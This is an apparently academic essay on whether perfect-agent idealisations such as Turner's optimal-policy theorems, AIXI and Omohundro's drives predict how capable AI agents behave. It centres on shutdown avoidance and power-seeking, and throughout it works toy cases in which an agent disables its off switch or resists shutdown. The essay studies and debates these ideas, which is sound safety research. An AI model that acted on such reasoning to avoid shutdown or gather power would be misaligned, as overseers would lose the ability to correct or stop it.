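3. Does the order of limits matter? If the population becomes infinite first, both variants survive however long we then wait. If we let time run on without end first, one variant dies out in every finite population, and making the population larger does not change this. In Batterman's magnet, likewise, an abrupt change appears if the number of spins goes to infinity before the temperature reaches its critical value, and does not appear if the temperature gets there first. When the order matters, we have to ask which quantity is closer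 to its extreme in the real system.

4. Does the result survive when an omitted feature is put back? Luo and Chua cite a principle of the philosopher John Earman, that an effect is not genuine if it disappears once we remove the idealisations. The population model leaves out mutation. Suppose that each newborn animal has a one in a million chance of switching to the other variant. The shares still hardly change from one generation to the next, so that result survives. But a variant that has died out can now come back, so it is no longer true that one of them eventually disappears for good, even though this was true of every finite population in the original model.

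## The view that perfect agents are a guide to capable ones

One reason to expect capable agents to resemble perfect ones is that they may try to become more like them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that a system pursuing a goal will have drives to model its own operation and improve itself. As it improves, it will clarify its goals and express them as a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. It will then try to maximise its expected score, as a rational agent in economics would. It will also have drives to protect itself and its goals and to acquire resources, which are also on Bostrom's later list. Omohundro expects these drives in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) repeats the point about resources for any system that maximises expected utility.

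Omohundro's argument also covers imperfect agents, since self-improvement moves them towards rationality. But it leaves open how close to rationality a system has to get before the drives affect its behaviour, and whether the drives grow steadily as it gets closer. Bostrom's claim that instrumental reasons predict behaviour better as intelligence rises leaves the same questions open. People who hold this view respond that the perfect agent is the right place to begin, and that some facts about it are too obvious for a capable agent to miss.

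### Starting from unlimited computing power

In *Unbounded analysis*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for beginning with perfect agents. Unbounded analysis means working out what a program would do with more computing power than any physical machine could supply.

Yudkowsky's main example is chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. The search is finite, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no real computer could complete it. Shannon then described methods that needed less computation, such as counting the pieces on each side and searching only some of the continuations. It took another 47 years and several new ideas for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

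Edgar Allan Poe had not even reached Shannon's starting point. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, he argued correctly that somebody was hiding inside it. But he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because in arithmetic each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess nothing determines how the opponent will reply. Poe lacked the idea of searching through the possible replies. Yudkowsky concludes that if we can't say how to solve a problem even with infinite computing power, we are confused about what the problem involves and certainly can't solve it with less.

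This is a good argument for studying unbounded programs, but it isn't enough to support a capability-limit argument. If a task is impossible with unlimited computing power, it is impossible for real machines too. But that doesn't mean real machines will carry out a possible task the way an unlimited one would. For example, Shannon's practical player relies on counting pieces, which his perfect player doesn't need to do.

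Yudkowsky also describes how the method can go wrong. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes are harder to catch, and a researcher may simplify away the puzzling part of the problem. Suppose we want to know how an agent could safely build a successor with the same goals. An agent can simulate its successor exactly only if it is larger than the successor, so assuming exact simulation makes the problem look easy but explains only how agents can build weaker ones.

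A similar difficulty affects AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky considers it a watershed because it was the first complete specification of such an agent and allowed people to say precisely how its values could differ from ours. However, the agent is separated from its environment by a barrier that only observations and actions can cross. Nobody has an equally complete specification of an agent that could damage its own hardware. A model with this barrier is poorly suited to studying shutdown, which happens to the hardware.

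Turner defends the study of optimal agents in similar terms, as a "relaxed problem". When a problem has too many constraints, one drops enough of them to make progress while keeping part of what made the problem difficult. Turner's own theorems began this way. Turner could not explain instrumental convergence in general, so he studied environments small enough to fit on a whiteboard and proved whatever he could about them. When the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that optimal policies might be a different phenomenon from intelligence, Turner compared them to the spherical cows of physicists' jokes. Someone who starts with a spherical cow and then asks which differences from real cows matter is better off than someone who refuses to think about spherical cows. The defence depends on both starting with the idealisation and then asking which differences matter, a second step that Luo and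 Chua call de-idealisation.

### What "most goals" means

The relaxed problem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a Markov decision process, an environment with a list of states and actions in which the chance of reaching each state next depends only on the current state and the action taken. A reward function gives each state a number. Turner and colleagues ask what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions.

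There are infinitely many reward functions, so they need a definition of "most reward functions". They compare each reward function with its own rearrangements. Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in a workshop, or in a garden. The rewards 9, 5 and 2 can be assigned to these states in six ways.

| Reward when off | Reward in workshop | Reward in garden | Best end state |
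|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 2 | Off |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | Workshop |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | Workshop |
| 5 | 2 | 9 | Garden |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | Garden |

Mathematicians call such a set of rearrangements an orbit. In this orbit, four reward functions favour staying on and two favour shutdown, and the split is the same for any three different numbers. Ties count for neither side. For example, rewards of 1, 1 and 0 have three rearrangements. One favours staying on, and in the other two shutdown ties for best.

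Turner and colleagues say a comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as oppose it, so "most" can mean as little as half. They extend the definition to probability distributions over reward functions, so it also covers cases where we are unsure what an agent's reward function will be.

Shutdown can't be the outcome that most reward functions favour. If being off is strictly better than everything else under some reward function, exchanging the rewards for "off" and "workshop" produces a function under which the workshop is better than being off. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favours shutdown is paired with its own counterpart that favours the workshop. The garden adds further reward functions that count against shutdown, and none that favour shutdown are left to match them.

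Every member of an orbit counts equally, however unlikely it is that anyone would build an agent with that reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They suggest it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit that don't reward bad behaviour.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s, γ) be the most discounted reward that any policy can expect to collect from state s under a given reward function R, including the reward R(s) for being in s at the start. Then

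POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)] over many reward functions

They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. A steady reward of 1 from the next step onwards adds up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. Without that factor, the total would usually grow without bound as γ approached 1.

Suppose we draw the reward for each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a state with only one future, such as being off for ever, receives that state's reward at every step, which is 1/2 on average. With γ = 0.9, the average discounted total is 5. Subtracting the first reward leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a POWER of 1/2.

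If the agent can instead choose between two states and stay in either, it takes the one with the higher reward. The chance that both rewards fall below x is x², so the higher one averages 2/3, which is the POWER. With three states to choose from, the POWER is 3/4, and with n it is n/(n + 1).

POWER also reflects how easily the agent can use its options. Suppose the agent can stay in its current state or visit a neighbouring one, but has to return straight after each visit. There are again two rewards to choose from, but the agent can collect the neighbour's at most every other step. For a very patient agent, the POWER of the first state is 7/12, or about 0.58.

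These figures depend on how we draw the rewards. If we consider only reward functions that give reward for being off, being off has the greatest possible POWER. The general results are again about orbits. A state that offers a copy of another state's options, and some extra ones, has at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions.

### Why shutdown is rarely optimal

The main theorem is about extremely patient agents. Total rewards become infinite at γ = 1, so Turner and colleagues instead compare the average reward per step over an endless future, and they call a policy that maximises this average-optimal. A one-off penalty averages to zero over an endless future, so in the toy case with a penalty for disabling the switch, it makes no difference whether the penalty is 5 or 500.

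Average reward depends only on the share of time that the agent eventually spends in each state, which we can call its long-run pattern. For example, an agent that alternates between the garden and the workshop spends half its time in each. Let D and D′ be two sets of patterns available to the agent. Suppose we can turn every pattern in D′ into a pattern in D by exchanging some pairs of states, so that D contains a copy of D′. Suppose also that any other patterns that could be best for some reward function involve none of the states in D or D′, so the exchange doesn't affect their value. Turner and colleagues prove that average-optimal policies are then at least as likely to end up in D as in D′, for most distributions over reward functions. If D has an additional pattern that is strictly the best for some reward function, the reverse claim is false.

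It follows that average-optimal policies tend not to settle in any one particular state when there are others to settle in. They may still pass through it, as a robot may pause in the middle of a room and then move on. But an agent can't leave shutdown, at least in this model, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid being shut down. They give Pac-Man as an example. If a ghost catches the player, the game is over, whereas a surviving player can still reach thousands of long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few of these functions resemble the game's usual score.

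If rewards are independent and uniform, each of n + 1 end states is equally likely to have the highest reward. If one of those states is shutdown, it is therefore best for exactly 1 goal in n + 1. That is 1 in 3 with two alternatives and 1 in 1,000 with 999. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's less technical account of the work, uses the same reasoning to show that this fraction approaches zero as end states are added.

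The same is true of every other end state, including one in which the agent has cured a disease. Shutdown is unusual only because entering it rules out all the rest. The count also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Turner explicitly treats shutdown as a single state. But suppose we distinguish ten ways of being off, depending on what the agent did beforehand, and the agent can choose among them. If there are also ten ways of staying on, shutdown is best for half of all goals.

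Since no real agent is infinitely patient, we also need to know what happens when γ is slightly below 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work. Their definitions imply that, for any single reward function, the optimal policies stop changing once γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the reward function. In our toy case, the agent disables the switch when γ is above 5/6 if the penalty is 5, and when γ is above 500/501 if the penalty is 500. No value of γ below 1 is close enough for every penalty.

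Another of their results applies at every value of γ. Suppose that one action gives the agent a copy of every option it would have after a second action, plus others, and that the two actions lead to separate parts of the environment. Then most reward functions favour the first action. For example, optimal policies will tend not to break a vase immediately, since this removes options. However, the copy has to match step by step, and few environments are that symmetrical.

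Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume finite environments, an agent that can observe everything, and an optimal policy, whereas learned policies are rarely optimal. They also note that irregular randomness can prevent one set of outcomes from containing a copy of another. They do not show that agents that seek power take it from others, and they found environments in which seeking POWER is a detour for most goals. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

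Andrew Critch, one of Turner's co-authors, noticed that the term "instrumental convergence" is misleading here. He asked "what, exactly, is doing the converging?", since the theorems are about optimal policies and involve no process that approaches them. Turner tried the name "robust instrumentality" instead, but it was not widely adopted. In Norton's terms, the theorems describe a possible limit system but, apart from the results about patience, leave out the sequence of improving agents.

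### What a capable agent would not miss

Turner accepts that a perfect agent can be a bad guide to a capable one. Suppose the laws of physics would give godlike powers to anyone who performed a very convoluted series of actions. A perfect agent would perform those actions immediately, whatever its goal. But a real superintelligence might never discover them, so we shouldn't expect it to do the same.

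In Turner's view, shutdown is different because the better option is easy to find. According to the theorems, most goals are better served by staying on. Humans are far from perfect agents, but if someone picks a goal at random, we can usually think of a plan that serves it better than being switched off. A more capable agent should be able to do so too.

Turner compares this with chess. We can't predict how Kasparov will open a game, but we can be confident that he won't let a weak player checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, we can rule out some things a superintelligence might do without knowing what it will do. For example, if we can think of a plan that would produce more paperclips than trading with humans, such as taking our resources, then a superintelligent paperclip maker can think of it too, so it won't keep us alive in order to trade.

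This argument uses the perfect agent only to establish which option is better. It bases the prediction on what we can already work out and on the assumption that a more capable agent can work it out too. It therefore gives a reason to expect the behaviour well before the limit, which is what Butterfield asked for.

We can return to the uniform rewards to check how much ability the argument requires. Suppose an agent can think of only k alternatives to shutdown, chosen at random, and stays on if any of them is better. It will stay on for k/(k + 1) of all goals, which is half with one alternative, 75 per cent with three, and about 91 per cent with ten. So an agent may tend to avoid shutdown after a very short search, even if there are a million end states. A perfect agent in that environment would accept shutdown for about one goal in a million, compared with one in eleven for the agent with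 ten alternatives. The real agent shares the perfect agent's tendency to avoid shutdown, but the strength of that tendency depends on how many alternatives it can find.

The comparison with Kasparov is weaker when it comes to goals. We know that Kasparov wants to win, but we don't know what goals an AI system will have, and training may not produce anything like a randomly chosen reward function. Turner agreed that this was an important and separate question. In 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of the role of reward in training. By then, Turner and Tadepalli had extended the results to many kinds of non-optimal agent in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

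### Gallow's objection

A different objection is that even perfect agents converge very little. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an ideally rational superintelligence called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. Sia's desires assign a value to each way the world might turn out. Gallow treats these values as independent random draws with the same average, each as likely to be above it as below. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected value.

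In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. This agrees with Turner's count when shutdown has only one alternative. Biases appear when there are more acts, because Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the values Sia gives to outcomes follow a normal distribution, two acts each lead to a known outcome, and a third gives even odds of two further outcomes. The third act's value is an average of two draws, so it is less likely to be very high or very low. Sia chooses it about 30 per cent of the time and each of the others about 35 per cent. However uncertain we make the third act, Sia never chooses it less than 25 per cent of the time.

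Gallow finds stronger biases when Sia makes a series of choices. If Sia is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when it takes one, it will probably not take the first. With a hundred equally uncertain prizes, the first is the best for only one set of desires in a hundred. Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose keeping them lets it choose between two outcomes later, while changing them commits it to a third. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three.

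Gallow and Turner therefore agree on much of the mathematics. But Gallow denies that a preference for having more choices is a preference for survival, and gives a version of Russian roulette as an example. At each stage, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play and face a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With up to ten rounds there are eleven plans, and only one takes the safe option immediately. If Sia is equally likely to adopt any plan, it will play the first round ten times out of eleven, and its chance of surviving the game is about 47 per cent. This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' theorem. Playing leads to a mixture of death and survival, and no exchange of states can turn certain safety into such a mixture, so the theorem's conditions aren't met.

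Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources and technology at little cost and would therefore be more likely to pursue them. Gallow answers that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want. Saying that Sia's costs will be low therefore assumes something about its desires, which we were supposed to know nothing about.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Similarly, even if Sia were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it might be unlikely to do either. It is also not obvious that a world without people would give Sia more choices, since other agents tend to force more decisions on it.

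These points weaken Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe, and the claim that there is a general drive for technology or self-improvement, more than they weaken the claim about shutdown. The bias towards more choices can be very strong when one option closes off nearly everything else. If Sia must choose between permanent shutdown and a future in which it can pick any of 99 other outcomes, it will stay on 99 times out of 100 on Gallow's own assumptions. We still don't know how often real decisions about shutdown are this lopsided, and Gallow thinks we need empirical work to find out what real decisions and desires will be like.

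Gallow's analysis also shows that there may be more than one kind of perfectly rational agent. Suppose Sia wants only paperclips and follows evidential decision theory, on which an agent should do whatever it would be most glad to learn it had done. Someone has studied Sia's program and predicted, with no chance of error, whether Sia will later hand over one paperclip. If the prediction was that it would, Sia has already received 100 paperclips. Before deciding whether to hand one over, Sia can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction.

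On one theory of rational planning, Sia should take into account what its future self will want to do. Once it knew the prediction, it would have no reason to hand over the paperclip, so it would have received nothing. It therefore gives up the 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, later hands over one more, and finishes with 9. On a rival theory, it should choose the best overall plan and stick to it. It then keeps the 90, hands over one, and finishes with 99. Philosophers disagree about which agent is perfect.

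Turner and colleagues avoid the problem because, in their environments, what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and nobody predicts the agent's policy in advance. But if developers study an AI system's program to decide whether to switch it off, its situation is more like the one Gallow describes. We would then have to decide which theory of rational planning it follows before we could say what a perfect agent would do.

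## The view that a perfect agent is a different kind of thing

Richard Ngo's objection to Turner is stronger than the complaint that perfect agents are unrealistic. He accepts that a model can leave things out and still be useful, but he thinks perfect agents and capable ones get their results in different ways and look alike only when computing power is infinite. If so, studying perfect agents could make people worse at predicting capable ones.

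Ngo describes AIXI as brute-force search, which is "a totally different thing" from intelligence. An optimal policy written out as a table of the best action for every situation is like a cheat sheet, because someone can use it to play perfectly without having any skill.

Ngo applies the same test to humans. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, so we could ask which arrangement of neurons would be best for having descendants. A person with that brain would probably be born knowing a vast amount, but this doesn't help us predict or change what people do. We can also predict things about imperfect agents without knowing what perfect ones would do. Ngo knows almost nothing about optimal play in the computer game StarCraft, but is confident that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, won't take over the world.

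Turner pointed out that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy. Ngo replied that the important proofs cover only agents that store a separate entry for each situation, whereas neural networks have to generalise to new situations. Ngo added that researchers would prefer a method that works to one that has a proof.

Ngo suspected that making Turner's cow spherical required giving it infinite mass. The model then predicts that the hill will fall into the cow, although it seems to predict that the cow will roll downhill. Turner later agreed that thinking about optimal policies had been misguided, and called not listening to Ngo a serious error. Turner still thinks the theorems show something interesting about agents that plan using an internal utility function.

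### AIXI and the lookup table

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines AIXI, an agent that combines a theory of prediction with a theory of choice. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. Each extra bit in a program halves its weight, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. As observations arrive, AIXI shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them. It then considers the possible sequences of actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 10^20 sequences to consider just ten steps ahead, for every program.

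No computer can run AIXI, but Hutter also describes a version that considers only programs up to length l and runs each for a limited time t. This version outperforms any other agent within the same limits, though it takes computing time on the order of t × 2^l. For programs of 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, 2^l is about 10^30. This supports Ngo's description. AIXI does well because it tries everything, and no agent with an ordinary computer can do that.

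Ngo compares this use of AIXI with a thought experiment from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block imagines programmers who list every hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When somebody types a sentence, a machine that stores the list finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. The machine could converse for an hour as well as a person, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

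By Block's rough figures, the memorising machine's list would contain about 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) argues that no memorising machine could pass such a test. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since the example is about what "intelligence" means, but this doesn't help someone who wants to predict real machines.

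Block also considers a suggestion based on a remark by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, that the task of intelligence is to avoid an explosion of search. This fits Ngo's argument. With unlimited computing power, a perfect agent wouldn't need to judge what to ignore, so it would lack the judgement that makes a limited agent capable. Block answers that human minds may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful, so the difference could be one of degree.

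### Whether the mechanism matters

In Norton's terms, Ngo could be right even if performance has a limit. As agents improve, their expected reward may approach the best possible without the agents becoming exhaustive searchers or giant tables. But Norton allows an idealisation to differ from its target in many ways, provided that it matches in the property we care about. Turner's theorems are about an agent's policy, however the agent computes it. If we only want to know whether an agent will resist shutdown, what happens inside it may not matter.

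Block's example can't answer this, because he stipulates that the machine replies as sensibly as a person. (*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this part of the argument, and holds that the machine's lack of intelligence does show in its linguistic behaviour.) Two systems that always behave alike are equally good guides to behaviour. The mechanism matters because it affects where real agents fall short of the limit.

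A machine could add numbers by looking up each sum in a table, or by adding column by column and carrying where necessary. If both methods work perfectly, they give the same answers. If the table loses a random one per cent of its entries, it fails on one sum in a hundred, however long the numbers are. If the column adder has a one per cent chance of error in each column, it gets 97 per cent of three-digit sums right, 82 per cent of twenty-digit sums, and 13 per cent of two-hundred-digit sums. We couldn't predict this difference by studying perfect addition.

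The same thing happens in our toy case about shutdown, where an agent with γ = 0.9 can give up 5 units of reward to disable the switch and then earn 1 at every later step. If the agent plans only seven steps ahead, it values the later rewards at 4.70 and lets the operators switch it off. If it plans eight steps ahead, it values them at 5.13 and disables the switch. The perfect agent is an accurate guide to any agent that plans at least that far ahead. But if an agent copies its actions from an incomplete table of the optimal policy, its foresight makes no difference. It disables the switch if its copy includes the entry for that action, even if it can't plan at all.

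So a difference in mechanism shows that a capability-limit argument needs a premise about how the agent works, but it doesn't refute the argument. Turner's claim that a capable agent would notice the advantage of staying on is plausible for a planner, but less so for an agent that learns only by trial and error, because such an agent can't learn from being permanently switched off.

In AIXI, the infinite limit itself also creates an apparent drive to survive. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that a model of a perfect agent can guide research only if some program can approximate it. The program's answer must eventually be good enough, though the program may keep revising it and we may never know when it has reached that point. They prove that no such program exists for AIXI as originally defined.

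One reason is that actions may tie. A program can estimate the values of two actions more and more closely without ever establishing that they are equal. This is harmless, because an agent that accepts a loss of up to ε can choose either. The other reason is that the original definition counts rewards only in futures that continue for ever. Suppose that an agent can take a reward of 1, after which its world ends, or a reward of 0.01, after which its world continues for ever with no more rewards. An agent that knows this but uses the original definition takes the 0.01, giving up 99 per cent of the available reward to survive.

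Leike and Hutter remove this behaviour by counting each reward when it arrives. With the new definition, a program can approximate an ε-optimal version of AIXI. Ngo's worry about the infinitely heavy cow is therefore justified for the original AIXI but not for Turner's theorems. In our toy case, too, the agent disables the switch because of rewards it will actually receive.

AIXI can still be useful as a standard of comparison, whether or not capable agents behave like it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure by definition.

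### The best program for a given machine

If perfect rationality is the wrong ideal, Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality could replace it. An agent is boundedly optimal if it runs the best program for its machine and environment. The time it spends thinking affects how well it does, because the world keeps changing in the meantime.

Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and an agent that has no answer by then gets nothing. We can calculate each procedure's average value on a slower or faster machine.

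| Machine speed | 2-second procedure | 5-second procedure | 7-second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Double | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Ten times | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

At each of these speeds, running several procedures in turn is no better than running the best one. With unlimited speed, the 7-second procedure would be best, but on the standard machine it is worse than the 5-second one. Suppose that only the 7-second procedure considers the off switch. The best program then ignores the switch on the two slower machines and considers it on the two faster ones. As speed increases, the agent starts considering the switch suddenly, when a different program becomes the best.

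Limited agents can also behave differently from perfect ones even when each plays as well as it can. In the prisoners' dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If perfect players know the number of rounds, they betray each other in every one. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with limited memory. If the number of states in each machine is less than exponential in the number of rounds, the players can settle into cooperating in almost every round. The outcome therefore depends on which limit we take first. If memory becomes unlimited first, the players betray each other however many rounds we then add, but if the number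 of rounds grows first while memory stays fixed, they can still cooperate.

Finding the best program for a machine is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also propose a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if there is a fixed factor k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. Such a program is "basically along the right lines" and only needs better hardware.

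They show how to build a program that meets this standard without knowing the deadline. It runs a program suited to a 1-second deadline, followed by programs suited to 2, 4 and 8 seconds. Just before the 8-second program finishes, almost 15 seconds have passed, and the best answer so far is from the 4-second program. The agent has therefore wasted nearly three quarters of its time, and a machine four times faster makes up for this.

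This makes Ngo's distinction more precise. If another program can solve a problem without searching everything, exhaustive search usually needs a speed-up that grows with the problem's difficulty to match it, so no fixed factor is enough. By this standard, exhaustive search differs in kind, not just in quality, from the programs that capable agents run.

If a capability-limit argument started from bounded optimality, we would ask what the best program for each of a range of machines would do about its off switch, rather than what a perfect agent would do. Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs will stay much the same over fairly wide variations in speed and size, as long as the machine is neither very small nor powerful enough to compute perfect decisions. If so, we could extrapolate from one realistic machine to another more safely than from a perfect agent to either. But finding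 the best program is much harder than describing a perfect agent. Russell and Subramanian could not identify the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory, and nobody should expect to identify the best program for a large neural network.

### What training delivers

Real AI systems are not bounded-optimal either, because developers train them instead of searching through all possible programs. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, criticise the common assumption that a trained system satisfies its stated objective. They divide the shortfall into three parts.

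Suppose we train a network to recognise insects in photographs, and the best possible rule would be wrong 1 per cent of the time. Our network may be too small to represent that rule, and the best one it can represent is wrong 2 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this 1-point difference approximation error, which is unrelated to approximation in Norton's sense. We also have a limited set of photographs, mostly of insects on leaves, so the rule that fits them best relies on the leaves and is wrong 5 per cent of the time in the world at large. This adds 3 points of estimation error. Finally, training stops before it finds that rule, which adds 1 point of optimisation error, so the network we get is wrong 6 per cent of the time.

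All three errors vanish only with unlimited network size, data and computing power. If we increase computing power alone, the network approaches the best rule for our photographs, which is still wrong 5 per cent of the time. More optimisation therefore takes us towards a perfect agent for the training data, which may not be a perfect agent for the task. Maier and colleagues add that, even without these errors, the stated objective would not fully capture what the developers wanted.

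This is a good reason not to assume that a system trained on some reward will act as a perfect maximiser of that reward. It is a weaker reason to doubt instrumental convergence, because the errors could be very small, and a system that misses its stated objective might still pursue some other goal very effectively. Maier and colleagues take instrumental convergence as a premise, citing Omohundro and Turner among others, and argue that strong optimisation is liable to cause loss of control. They also argue that training favours systems that keep functioning because these score better, which doesn't require the systems to be perfect agents.

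Maier and colleagues connect the shortfall with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Suppose we choose among designs by a score equal to a design's true worth plus an error. True worth is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is zero except for about one design in a million, which scores 100 points too high. If we pick the top scorer out of 10,000 designs, its true worth is about 3.8 on average. If we pick it out of ten million, there will be about ten overrated designs, one of them will win, and its true worth will average only about 1.5. Searching a thousand times as many designs has made the result worse, and the smaller search would probably not have revealed the problem.

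In the mathematical results that Maier and colleagues rely on, much depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme true worth. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues emphasise that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. That is a reason for caution about strong optimisation, but it also means that their argument lacks the error bound we would want from a limit argument.

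### Goals that would restrain a perfect agent

Thorstad's main objection, which has little to do with limits, is that an argument about AI catastrophe needs the strongest of three claims, while evidence that power is useful supports only the weakest. We have already distinguished the first two, that power would help with many goals and that agents will pursue it. Thorstad adds the third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue something like power far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeed. The third doesn't follow from the second, since most people pursue money to some extent but hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

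One might reply that AI systems will lack our scruples because developers can't specify goals accurately. Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely, but notes that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned. Catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or whose other goals far outweigh that concern. As evidence that language models don't make such crude trade-offs, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. The model could recognise the right answer in a conversation, but this is weak evidence about what an agent would do during a long task.

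Thorstad also argues that Turner's theorem supports the wrong premise. An agent that wants to save whales may avoid shutdown so that it can keep saving them, without wanting to disempower anyone. We can't infer catastrophe from shutdown avoidance without knowing what the agent's goals are and what it would do to stay running.

Another of Thorstad's examples replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner's method of counting implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this, engineers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If we instead say that a sophisticated agent would see those states as much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do. This adds to the earlier problem about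 counting ten ways of being off.

We also learn little about which agents are likely to exist by rearranging rewards. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have turned out to be one. If we add blackmail and murder as options, most rearrangements favour a crime, but the person is no more dangerous than before. Thorstad thinks the same may be true of AI systems with some capacity to learn values and reasonably good training.

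These points would apply to perfect agents too. Better optimisation makes an agent with scruples keep to them more reliably, but whether they stop it from disabling the switch depends on their form. In our toy case with γ = 0.9, raising the penalty for disabling the switch from 5 to 20 makes a perfect agent accept shutdown, since staying on is worth only 9. At γ = 0.99, staying on is worth 99, so the agent disables the switch despite the penalty. A fixed penalty that restrains one agent can therefore fail to restrain a more patient one, while an absolute prohibition would restrain both.

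Ngo raised the related possibility that training is good at producing agents that follow rules of conduct but bad at producing agents that plan for consequences. Ngo expected Turner to reply that such agents wouldn't be optimal, but thought the mistake was to talk about optimality here. Whether this is an objection about limits depends on why the agent follows the rule. If it values the rule for its own sake, a perfect version of it would follow the rule too. If it follows the rule only because it can't plan well enough to do better, it may drop the rule as its planning improves.

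## The view that the argument does not need a perfect agent

Both views so far start from the perfect agent and differ on how far its behaviour carries over to agents that make mistakes. Turner and Tadepalli avoid this question by proving a tendency for many kinds of decision-maker at once, including some that choose badly. The perfect agent is one of them, but the general proof doesn't rely on it. If this works, we can do without the perfect agent, as Norton thinks physicists can do without infinite systems.

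### Retargetable decisions

Turner and Tadepalli use a simplified Pac-Man with three possible endings. A ghost catches Pac-Man immediately, or Pac-Man survives and eats either a cherry or an apple. Six possible utility functions assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, one value to each. The table shows the chance of survival for four kinds of agent. The maximiser picks the ending with the highest value and the minimiser the one with the lowest. The satisficer picks at random among endings worth at least 3, and the random chooser ignores the values.

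| Value of ghost | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer | Random chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

For the maximiser, survival is best in four rows and death in two. Survival is also best for the minimiser in four rows, but not the same four. For the satisficer, survival is better in two rows, and neither outcome is better in the rest.

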